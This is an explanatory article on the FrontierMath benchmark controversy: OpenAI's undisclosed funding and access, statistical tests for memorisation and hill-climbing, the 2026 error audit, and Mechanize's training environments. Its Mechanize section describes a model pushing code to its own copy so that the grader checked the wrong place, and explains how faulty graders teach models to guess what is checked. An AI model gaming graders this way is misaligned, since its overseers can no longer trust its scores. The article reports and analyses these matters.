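OpenAI also contributed to this confusion. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* criticizes the company for announcing o3's score without breaking it down by difficulty, so readers could not tell how many of the solved problems came from the easiest quarter.

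Rute nonetheless thought that people were "being way too hard" on Epoch. He believed it had made a huge mistake, but he pointed out that older benchmarks were often public, so any company could train on them, and that some contained a lot of mistakes. For years people had loosely trusted OpenAI and Google when they said they tried not to train on such tests, and Rute asked why they should stop trusting OpenAI because it had received FrontierMath early. He also warned readers that he had conflicts of interest as an AI researcher. His comparison defends OpenAI better than it defends Epoch, because people can discount scores on a benchmark they know is public, while readers of the FrontierMath announcement did not know they had a reason to do so.

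Joseph Myers, who contributes to Lean's library of formal mathematics, answered Rute's question by saying that mathematicians look up one another's grants in public databases and routinely thank their funders in print. He said they also treat a result with some suspicion until they have seen a paper, whereas AI companies often announce results in a blog post or a video. Myers added that because some companies had trained on copyrighted or private material without permission, it was natural to suspect that a company with access to some data might use it. His answer helps explain why an omission that Rute found forgivable looked so bad to other mathematicians, though it is not evidence that OpenAI misused FrontierMath.

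### Exclusive access for one developer

Some critics worried less about honesty than about what OpenAI could do with the problems. A LessWrong commenter argued that many contributors had believed they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI. Instead, the commenter said, they had given OpenAI a score to optimise, because it could test small experimental models on the problems as often as it liked. The commenter thought this advantage would bring dangerous systems closer, and that Epoch had betrayed the contributors' trust by providing it.

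One reader in the same thread first commented that the affair "doesn't seem like a huge deal". After some discussion, the reader decided it was "kind of a big deal" that Epoch had presented FrontierMath as something nobody could use for hill-climbing, when OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could. The reader still thought the late disclosure of the funding was relatively minor.

Others thought the harm was small. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argued that OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for testing, or hire mathematicians to write new ones with only a short delay. Epoch wanted to forecast AI progress, so it had good reason to let companies run the benchmark themselves. Getting a model's best performance can be expensive. The commenter estimated that OpenAI had spent around $400,000 on another test, ARC, enough to pay two or three researchers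 at Epoch.

The post's author accepted that OpenAI could have commissioned similar problems directly, but only if the same mathematicians had been equally willing to work for it. The argument about access therefore depends on the one about consent. If most contributors would happily have written problems for OpenAI, Epoch saved the company a few months at most, and Epoch's silence changed little. If many would have refused, Epoch's reputation got OpenAI problems that it might not have been able to buy directly. Nobody surveyed the contributors, so the size of this effect is a guess.

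One commenter offered a different defence. They granted that FrontierMath might speed AI up a little, but expected the benefit of informing the world to outweigh this, partly because they cared more about how abruptly AI improves than about when, and saw no clear effect of FrontierMath on abruptness. They said they could easily change their mind. Their opponent gave this view less than a 15% chance of being right and doubted that better information would help much if Epoch's leaders avoided talking about the risks in public. The defender agreed that Epoch had been wrong to keep quiet.

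### The verbal promise not to train

The only protection Epoch had cited against misuse of the problems OpenAI held in full was the verbal agreement Besiroglu had mentioned. One commenter replied, "Get that agreement in writing," and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A written commitment would have carried a legal risk for OpenAI if a whistleblower revealed that the company had broken it. But the contributor who doubted the value of such a commitment argued that, besides compliance being hard to check, developers often train on material without noticing. Bruce asked what Epoch had done before signing to get something stronger than a verbal promise. The clarification a few days later did not mention the promise.

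Besiroglu argued partly that OpenAI had an interest in not training on the problems. He wrote that a company benefits greatly from a test its models have not seen, and OpenAI's staff had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out". Some critics accepted this. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argued that OpenAI was unlikely to have trained on the problems, because the dataset was too valuable to waste on memorisation. Another critic was less sure and warned that the company might break its word if doing so would speed up its progress.

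The promise's wording was a more immediate problem because it covered only training and did not rule out hill-climbing, which many of the critics feared.

McAleese's statement went further than the promise in this respect. He wrote that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3" and had not trained on anything derived from the benchmark, inspired by it or aimed at it. He said he was "extremely confident" because OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version it would announce. If this is accurate, it answers Marcus's question about indirect training and contradicts the rumour about validation that Meemi had spread. Meemi wrote that, in that case, spreading it had been wrong and misleading.

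The dates partly support McAleese. Work on the commissioned problems seems to have started around September 2024, so OpenAI had little time to use them before it announced o3 in December. But in his statement he described two existing models and made no commitment about later ones. McAleese had also called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable", and Meemi asked what their value could be if they did not guide development. Meemi expected OpenAI to use FrontierMath to guide its future models, because it could have advertised a high score just as well on a benchmark that somebody else owned.

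### Why OpenAI wanted secrecy

Neither Epoch nor OpenAI has publicly explained why OpenAI wanted to keep its involvement confidential. One possible reason is publicity, since a score of 25% was more impressive on a test that seemed independent than on one OpenAI had paid for. OpenAI gave its permission to disclose shortly before it announced o3, which fits this explanation, but the disclosure came out on the day of the announcement, which would have been an odd choice for a company determined to hide the link. One LessWrong commenter found it so sloppy that they could not decide between malice and carelessness. OpenAI may also have had an ordinary commercial reason. It had not announced o3 in November, and news that it was buying hundreds of very hard mathematics problems would have given competitors a hint about its work.

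It is also unclear how hard Epoch resisted. Besiroglu wrote that it should have negotiated harder. Another employee, who was not involved in the negotiations, inferred from this that better terms had been possible. One commenter, who had known Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, for about ten years, was confident that "his heart is in the right place". The commenter thought Sevilla had arguably made a wrong call the first time he dealt with real power. Someone replied that good intentions do not protect people from incentives and only change how long they take to give in and what excuses they make.

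The affair immediately made commenters suspicious of Epoch's next project, a test of how well AI models use computers, and they asked whether OpenAI was funding it too. One asked Epoch to promise to disclose all funding from companies, give no company access to its benchmarks and sign no more secrecy agreements about them. The same commenter suggested getting around any existing agreements by letting people ask whether Epoch had an undisclosed funder, to which Epoch could answer yes, no or "can't reply". The employee's best guess was that the new benchmark would stay private and under Epoch's control "to the extent this is feasible for us", but he stressed that this was not a public commitment. When another commenter asked whether keeping FrontierMath private had been feasible in the same sense, the employee said he wasn't completely sure.

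## Whether OpenAI's access affected its scores, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on FrontierMath, and one of its researchers had denied that the company used it to develop o3. Nobody outside OpenAI could check either statement directly, but scores published over the next two years make it very unlikely that OpenAI's models memorised a large part of the benchmark. It is much harder to tell from the scores whether OpenAI used the problems to build better models.

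### How access could help, and what trace it would leave

The most obvious way to misuse the problems would be to train a model on them and their answers. Such a model would do much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the rest. It would also do nearly as well on the hardest problems as on the easiest, because it could recall the answers without solving the problems, and it would repeat any mistakes in Epoch's answer key.

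Hill-climbing with small experimental models would be harder to detect. Gains from luck would disappear on new problems, but real improvements to the training method would raise scores on every set of problems, so comparing scores between sets would not reveal them.

Critics also suggested that OpenAI could use FrontierMath to test a process reward model, a second model that some developers use to guide a reasoning model by grading each step of a solution. Checking whether the grader accepts sound steps and rejects bad ones requires hard problems with reliable worked solutions, and FrontierMath would suit this well. Testing a grader isn't the same as training on the problems, so it would not obviously break OpenAI's promise. A better grader would help with all kinds of mathematics, so the improvement would again show up equally on problems OpenAI had never seen.

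Access also had publicity value. OpenAI could run the benchmark at any time, with any amount of computing power, and announce the result at a launch before anyone else had tested the model. If it used this freedom to make its models look better, its announced scores would be higher than the ones Epoch measured later.

Some defenders of Epoch replied that none of this mattered much, because a laboratory could commission its own problems. Google DeepMind has since done so. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes testing a Google system on 100 unleaked research-level problems from professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. These problems are much like those in FrontierMath. OpenAI therefore seems to have gained a head start and a larger set, but nothing that a wealthy competitor could not obtain. It is unclear how long the head start lasted,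 because Google has not said when it collected its problems.

### Two large gaps in 2025

In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, solved more than 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use Python. Epoch measured 11% in its own test. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a contributor to the benchmark complained of being exhausted by how hard it was to find out a given model's score.

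*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 18 April 2025 Epoch published a score of about 10% for the released version of o3, compared with the 25% announced the previous December. The smaller o4-mini scored 15% to 19%.

Elliot Glazer of Epoch pointed out that OpenAI's announcements had given two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch's results were close to the lower scores. Glazer did not know exactly what OpenAI had done to get the higher ones.

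Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons for the gaps. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It might have spent more computing power on each answer. Or it might have tested the models on the 180 problems of the November 2024 version, whereas Epoch used 290 problems from February 2025.

The difference in problems can't be the whole explanation. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set contained nearly all of those 180 problems and o3 had failed all the added problems, it would still have scored about 45 out of 290, or 16%. The same calculation for o3-mini gives 20%, nearly twice the score Epoch found.

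Computing power probably explains more. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said on the December broadcast that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computation while answering. Glazer had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run and described it as extremely long, with counterarguments, many corrected errors and backtracking until the model reached a path with high confidence. Raising the token budget alone may not have the same effect, however. When Epoch later gave GPT-5 ten times its usual budget, the score rose only from 25% to 29%, because GPT-5 had rarely used up the smaller one.

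Access to tools is a weaker explanation, at least for o3-mini. Epoch's scaffold also let the model run Python, so OpenAI's scaffold would have had to be much better at using it.

The o3 model itself had also changed. Crouse noted that OpenAI's December score came from a prerelease version. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview on its separate reasoning test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI's access to Epoch's problems would not explain that result, so a weaker released model is a plausible reason for much of the drop on FrontierMath.

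Memorised answers seem unlikely to explain the gaps. A model that knew the answers would not have needed such long reasoning to reach them. It would also have known them in Epoch's test, since OpenAI had the solutions to most of Epoch's 290 problems, and scores of 10% and 11% leave little room for memorised answers in the released models. One detail does fit memorisation, which would produce similar scores across the difficulty tiers. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest tier, hardly less than its overall score, while Epoch found that a version with less reasoning effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two.

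The gaps are better evidence that access was valuable for publicity. The 25% that made headlines came from a test that only OpenAI could run at the time, and Glazer was "pretty sure" that no member of the public could get such results from o3-mini. The figure misled experts too. On hearing it, Glazer expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a later trial of o3-mini, whose best FrontierMath score was even higher. As far as its author knew, o3-mini could not solve a single recent olympiad problem.

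### Comparing problems OpenAI had with problems it lacked

In March 2025 the contributor quoted above noticed that Epoch did not seem to have published any results for its promised holdout set. Epoch later published results for a few models, mostly on Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that it released in July 2025.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, excluding public samples, Tiers 1–3 had 290 problems and Tier 4 had 48. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all the problem statements and 237 of the solutions. The other 53 problems were held out, slightly more than the 50 Epoch AI had announced. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 problems and neither for the other 20. The Tier 4 holdout is stricter because OpenAI could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve the 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers.

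GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3 it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Epoch said that neither difference was statistically significant but did not show the calculation.

The rounded percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts. In Tiers 1–3 they must be 123 out of 237 and 22 out of 53, which add up to 145 out of 290, or exactly 50%. If access made no difference and both sets were equally hard, the gap between the two percentages would have a standard error of

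√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 percentage points. The observed gap of 10.4 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and the usual threshold for significance is about 2. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements directly, gives a similar answer. If one scattered the 145 correct answers at random over the 290 problems, a split at least this uneven would come up about 22% of the time.

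The Tier 4 difference is closer to statistical significance. The counts are 11 correct out of the 20 held-out problems and 7 out of the other 28, a gap of 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 14. The gap is significant by the simple formula, but that formula is unreliable with so few problems. The exact test assumes that the 18 correct answers fall at random among the 48 problems. Under that assumption, the held-out 20 would receive 11 or more of them 3.5% of the time and 4 or fewer 3.3% of the time. The total of about 7% is just above the conventional limit of 5%, so Epoch's statement was right for both comparisons.

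Samples this small could miss a large effect. The true gap would need to be about 21 points in Tiers 1–3, and about 40 points in Tier 4, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised the answers to 25 problems it could not otherwise solve, its overall score on Tiers 1–3 would have risen by almost nine points, but a test of this size would have detected the effect only a little more than a quarter of the time.

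Epoch has published the same comparison for two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Pro (in *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.2 Pro (in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). It does not appear to have published one for any competitor's model. The last column shows the result of the exact test for each pair of counts.

| Model and tier | Solved, of those OpenAI had solutions to | Solved, of those held out | Chance of a split this uneven |
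|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (solved in either of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Tier 4 | Not published (5 of 48 in total) | Not published | – |
| Google's AI co-mathematician, Tier 4 | Not published (23 of 48 in total) | Not published | – |

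Only GPT-5.2 Pro's result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and that model did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch said there was "no evidence of over-fitting." That is fair, but the three Tier 4 results are not independent, because related models attempted the same 48 problems. The most likely reason for the recurring gap is that the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier for AI models. If so, they are a poor comparison group, because the difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from access.

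Competitors' scores on each set of problems would show whether this happened. Suppose a Google model solved 20% of the 28 problems OpenAI had seen and 50% of the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro would then be five points ahead on each set, and OpenAI's access would have made no visible difference. If the Google model instead solved 5% and 55%, OpenAI's whole lead would come from the problems it had seen, which would look suspicious. Epoch must have the data, since it ran or graded the tests.

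GPT-5's failures are better evidence against memorisation than any of these splits. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3, in which it solved 134 problems at least once and never solved the other 156. Even if those 156 included all 53 held-out problems, OpenAI had the solutions to at least 103 problems that GPT-5 never solved. Epoch then gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it failed all 1,000. A model that had learned most of the answers in training would surely have recalled some of the answers GPT-5 missed.

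In the same study, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, which might raise suspicion about OpenAI's access. OpenAI ran the model 16 times itself, and Epoch graded the answers. ChatGPT Agent was also the only model in the study that could search the web. Epoch thought this explained the difference, because some problems require the solver to adapt obscure results. Epoch did not give a breakdown of the 14 problems, which would have helped to test that explanation.

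### The audit of 2026

OpenAI noticed during its own testing that FrontierMath had more errors than expected, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch then started an independent audit, using GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and said it believed most of the flags were valid. The final figure was 42%.

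OpenAI's access helped expose faults that Epoch's reviewers had missed. This also suggests that OpenAI's staff were examining the problems and solutions quite closely by 2026, though anyone who evaluates a model carefully would look into its failures.

On 12 June Epoch AI released a corrected version, FrontierMath v2.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
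| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

As recently as October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and allowed for 10% to be cautious.

Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists a score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 on the old Tier 4, or 17 of 48 problems. On v2 the model scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Corrections could account for most of the difference. If GPT-5.5 had kept its 17 correct answers and also solved all 12 repaired problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 private problems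 left in the tier, or 71%.

The errors change the meaning of many earlier scores. Only about 57% of the original problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound, so a perfect mathematician might have scored little more than that. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% and GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% were probably close to the ceiling, and the small difference between them may be weak evidence of which model was better. In October 2025, an Epoch study found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that the models of the time would never get beyond 70%. The match between the two 57% figures is partly a coincidence, since models can sometimes guess what a faulty problem was supposed to ask. Still, errors in the answer key must explain a good part of the models' apparent limit.

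The faulty problems also make the holdout comparisons less reliable. If they were spread unevenly, one set would look harder than the other for reasons unrelated to access. For example, if 15 of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had were faulty and unsolvable, but only 4 of the 20 held-out ones were, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 7 of the 13 sound problems OpenAI had (54%) and 11 of the 16 sound held-out ones (69%). The gap would shrink from 30 points to 15. Epoch's published totals don't show how the errors were distributed between the two sets.

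But wrong answers in the key also make memorisation easier to detect. A model that works through a problem will usually get a different answer from a wrong key and lose the point, whereas one that has memorised the key will repeat the mistake and be marked correct. If an OpenAI model had produced a wrong 20-digit number that appeared only in Epoch's files, the match would be hard to explain innocently. Simpler mistakes might have an innocent explanation, because a model can make the same wrong assumption as the problem's author. Epoch has the old answers and the records of many runs, but it does not appear to have published a check for such matches.

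The public evidence is consistent with OpenAI's models having solved the problems rather than learned the answers. In January 2026 Epoch found a mistake in the statement of one of its public sample problems. Several models had been correctly answering the problem as misstated and had received no credit. If OpenAI's models had learned the faulty answer key, the corrections should have lowered their scores relative to their competitors' scores. But the rankings did not shift against OpenAI, and GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 doubled.

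### Hill-climbing and the scores of competitors

The splits and the errors cannot show whether OpenAI used FrontierMath for hill-climbing. A model that had memorised 24 extra answers would gain about ten percentage points on the 237 problems and none on the 53 held-out problems, so a large enough holdout set would reveal the memorisation. But if experiments on FrontierMath had led OpenAI to a training method that raised its models' real ability from 40% to 50%, the models would also score 50% on the held-out problems, and the comparison would show no gap.

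The contributor who complained about the gap in o3-mini's scores thought OpenAI was "likely (at least indirectly) hill-climbing" on FrontierMath, but gave no evidence. OpenAI's denial covered only o1 and o3.

Competitors' scores offer a rough check. If access had given OpenAI a large and lasting advantage, its models should have stayed well ahead of those from companies that had never seen the problems. The table shows the leading results on Tier 4.

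| Version and date | OpenAI | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 13% | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 10% |
| Old version, January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 31% | Gemini 3 Pro, 19% |
| Old version, first half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 40% | Claude Opus 4.7, 23%; Google's AI co-mathematician, 48% |
| v2, mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, about 75% | Claude Fable 5, 88% |
| v2, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% | Claude Fable 5, 90.2% |

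These comparisons are uneven because some of the systems had web search or used far more computing power. OpenAI was clearly ahead among ordinary models in early 2026. Its access may have contributed to that lead, or its models may simply have been better at mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 early in the year, but by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

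Google's result came from an unusually careful test. Its AI co-mathematician is a team of software agents, built on the Gemini models, that splits a problem into parallel lines of work and has other agents review the results. Zheng and colleagues report that Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and that Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no system had solved before, and missed two that others had solved. It had up to 48 hours for each problem and no limit on tokens.

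Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that does most of the system's work, scored 19% by itself. Better organisation and more computing power therefore more than doubled the score without special training, which makes it more plausible that the gap between o3's 25% and 10% had a similar cause. The test also shows that a developer could take the record without access to FrontierMath. However, Google had been testing the system on 100 problems of its own, so a developer might still need a comparable set.

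By then few Tier 4 problems remained unsolved. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems across all attempts, and Epoch wrote that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Sina reported on 12 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to distinguish between the best models. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

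OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for Astra corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra therefore missed at most one of the problems that Epoch still held out, so memorised answers cannot explain its score. Hill-climbing on FrontierMath may still have helped OpenAI reach that level sooner. Checking this would require OpenAI's records of which experiments it ran on the problems and what it changed as a result, which OpenAI has not published.

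## Mechanize: who left Epoch and what the company builds, 2025 and 2026

On 17 April 2025, three months after the dispute over FrontierMath, two of the people who had run the project announced a new company, Mechanize. They were Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, and Ege Erdil, who had supervised the benchmark's contracted authors. They had founded the company with Matthew Barnett, another Epoch researcher. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to AI developers, who use them to train their models. Critics attacked the company's aim of automating all work, and the founders defended that aim on moral grounds.

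### The launch

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that they would produce "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" to enable the full automation of the economy. They thought AI models at the time were too unreliable for most jobs, because the models lost track of long documents and could not carry out long plans. They expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labour rather than from scientific breakthroughs by "geniuses in a data center", a phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

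Mechanize's founders gave the size of their market as the wages of everyone who works, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. But these figures are what employers might save if machines did everything, and a company that sells training material could collect only a tiny part of that. Its customers are AI labs, whose budgets for such material are far smaller. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had considered spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the next year, a figure Barber and Denain cited in Epoch's own newsletter.

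The company started with a much narrower aim. Besiroglu said at the launch that its immediate focus was white-collar work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* (2025). By September, it was building environments only for AI agents that write software.

The founders didn't expect to reach the larger goal soon. In The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Barnett estimates that AI able to do any job on a computer is 10 to 20 years away, and Besiroglu and Erdil estimate 20 to 30 years. Erdil's estimate was longer in November 2023, when his median forecast for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years, though that question is slightly different.

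Epoch says that Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize. Only two of the three, Erdil and Barnett, have been publicly identified. They and Besiroglu signed the launch statement, and Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, names the same three people. The fourth person may have joined as an ordinary employee. Dyos reports that Barnett had already left Epoch by the launch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". During that time, two senior people at a nonprofit that evaluates AI models were also founders of a company that hoped to sell to the models' developers.

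### The investors

The launch announcement on X, which LatestLY reproduced, named seven investors:

- Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot
- Daniel Gross, who often invests with Friedman
- Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe
- Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster
- Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic
- Marcus Abramovitch, an investor

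Friedman therefore backed both of the founders' projects early. Dean and Douglas worked for companies that could become Mechanize's customers. Open Philanthropy, which had provided nearly all of Epoch's large donations up to 2024, was not on the list. Any help its money gave Mechanize was indirect, through the skills, contacts and reputations the founders had gained at Epoch.

Dean's name later disappeared from the copy of the announcement on Mechanize's website, and the company's home page did not mention him in May 2026. Mechanize's job advertisement *Software Engineer*, still circulating in June, named him. Neither Dean nor the company has publicly explained the difference.

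### How a model learns from a task

A language model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The environment supplies the task, a simulated computer to do it on, and the scoring program.

Mechanize compares a task to the take-home test a programmer might get when applying for a job. To train models to add features to an existing web application, for example, an engineer writes a prompt that describes the feature and sets up a container, a sealed-off simulated computer that holds the application's code and a programmer's usual tools. There may also be a simulated colleague to answer the model's questions about unclear requirements. The model reads files, edits them, runs the application and decides when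 it has finished.

A grader then evaluates the result, partly by running ordinary software tests that check, for example, whether the new page loads and shows the right data. These tests are reliable, but the prompt has to specify every detail they check. The engineer can therefore also have a second language model score the work against a list of criteria, such as whether the new code follows the conventions of the existing code. This is more flexible, but the second model may score the same work differently each time.

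The lab that buys the task runs it many times with the same model. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the attempts differ. One widely used method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. Each success has a reward of 1 and each failure a reward of 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are

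success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the words and actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failed attempts slightly less likely. Nobody has to identify which step led to success. The algorithm also reinforces any foolish steps in a successful attempt, but over thousands of tasks, useful habits should appear in successes more often than foolish ones.

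| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows show why a model learns nothing from some tasks. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero for each attempt, so the lab has paid for eight attempts that leave the model unchanged. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

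Larger groups of attempts help with hard tasks. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight will contain no success in 92% of cases, because 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92. With 64 attempts, the group size DeepSeek used, that falls to 53%. If the model solves a task only once in a thousand attempts, a group of 64 will still contain no success 94% of the time. Partial marks also help, because a grader that gives one failed attempt 0.1 and another 0.4 creates a difference to learn from, even if no attempt completes the task.

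This means that a supplier's tasks lose their training value over time. A task that a model solves one time in four is good training material, but once the model improves enough to solve it nearly every time, the lab will need a harder one. Mechanize tells new engineers that the most common beginner's mistake is to underestimate current models, and advises them to make whatever they had planned to ask for ten times harder.

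### When the grader is wrong

Most of the work on a task is quality control. Mechanize's engineers rarely write code any more. They direct AI agents that write the code and tests. The engineers then read transcripts of models attempting the task to check whether the failures are due to the model. Each finished task comes with an explanation of why leading models fail it.

In one of Mechanize's examples of what can go wrong, a model was prompted to push its work to the main branch, which means uploading the finished code to the project's principal copy. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed to the main branch there. The grader checked only the original, which was unchanged, and gave a score of zero.

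Such a mistake makes a benchmark score somewhat too low, but it does more damage in training. If two attempts out of eight happened to push to the place the grader checked, each would get an advantage of +1.73, however poor its code was, while better code pushed elsewhere would get −0.58. The model would learn to guess what the grader checks. FrontierMath's many faulty problems would have had a similar effect on any model trained on them.

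Mechanize prefers failures that reveal bad working habits. In one, a model settled an ambiguous requirement on its own when it should have asked the people concerned. In another, it wrote English text directly into the pages of an application designed for several languages. A human programmer could make either mistake and still pass most automatic tests, so Mechanize also uses a model as a grader.

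### A benchmark problem has the same parts

Mechanize's *Junior Software Engineer*, another job advertisement, defines a task as a prompt, an environment and an automated grader. A FrontierMath problem has all three: the question, the computer on which the model can run Python, and the program that checks its answer. To train a model on the benchmark, a lab would only have to run groups of attempts at each problem and feed the scores into the formula above. Mechanize says its customers use its tasks either to train models or to measure what they can do, and a task need not change between the two uses.

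The founders' experience at Epoch was therefore useful at Mechanize. They had recruited experts to write hard problems, designed automatic checks, and looked for ways to get the right answer without solving the problem. Mechanize's engineers do much the same with software.

But a good benchmark isn't necessarily a good training set. FrontierMath has 300 problems, while DeepSeek trained R1 on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. In *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, jxzhangjhu points out that a few hundred tasks are enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Many of Epoch's problems were also too hard to be useful for training. In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 failed to solve 156 of them in any of 32 runs, so training it on the benchmark with 32 attempts at each problem would probably have taught it nothing from more than half of them. This gives some further support to OpenAI's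 denial that it trained on FrontierMath. In 2024, models solved 2% or less of the problems, so OpenAI would have gained very little from training on them apart from memorised answers.

The two kinds of work also serve different people. Epoch tests models from every company and publishes the scores, so outsiders learn how the models perform, even if a developer benefits too. Mechanize sells its tasks to labs, and the immediate result is a better model or a test score that the lab keeps private.

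### Essays on how to train AI to work

The founders have explained their plans in essays on the company's website. The essays are also advertisements, and several end with an appeal for job applicants, but they contain specific arguments and predictions.

Mechanize's founders argue in *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025) that a shortage of realistic environments will soon hold back reinforcement learning. Simple environments had been good enough while AI agents were too weak for anything else, but those environments couldn't test whether code would be easy to maintain or whether an agent had avoided an early decision that would be hard to reverse. The founders' immediate goal was to end this shortage. According to The Decoder, they expected software engineering to be among the first kinds of office work that AI would partly automate and among the last that it would fully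 automate, because the job also includes planning, coordination and years of maintenance.

A month later, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) discussed how much material labs would need. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, researchers usually had to adapt a language model separately to each kind of task. GPT-3 had learned from so much varied text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. The founders expected reinforcement learning to produce models with a similar ability to handle new tasks once labs trained them on thousands of varied environments.

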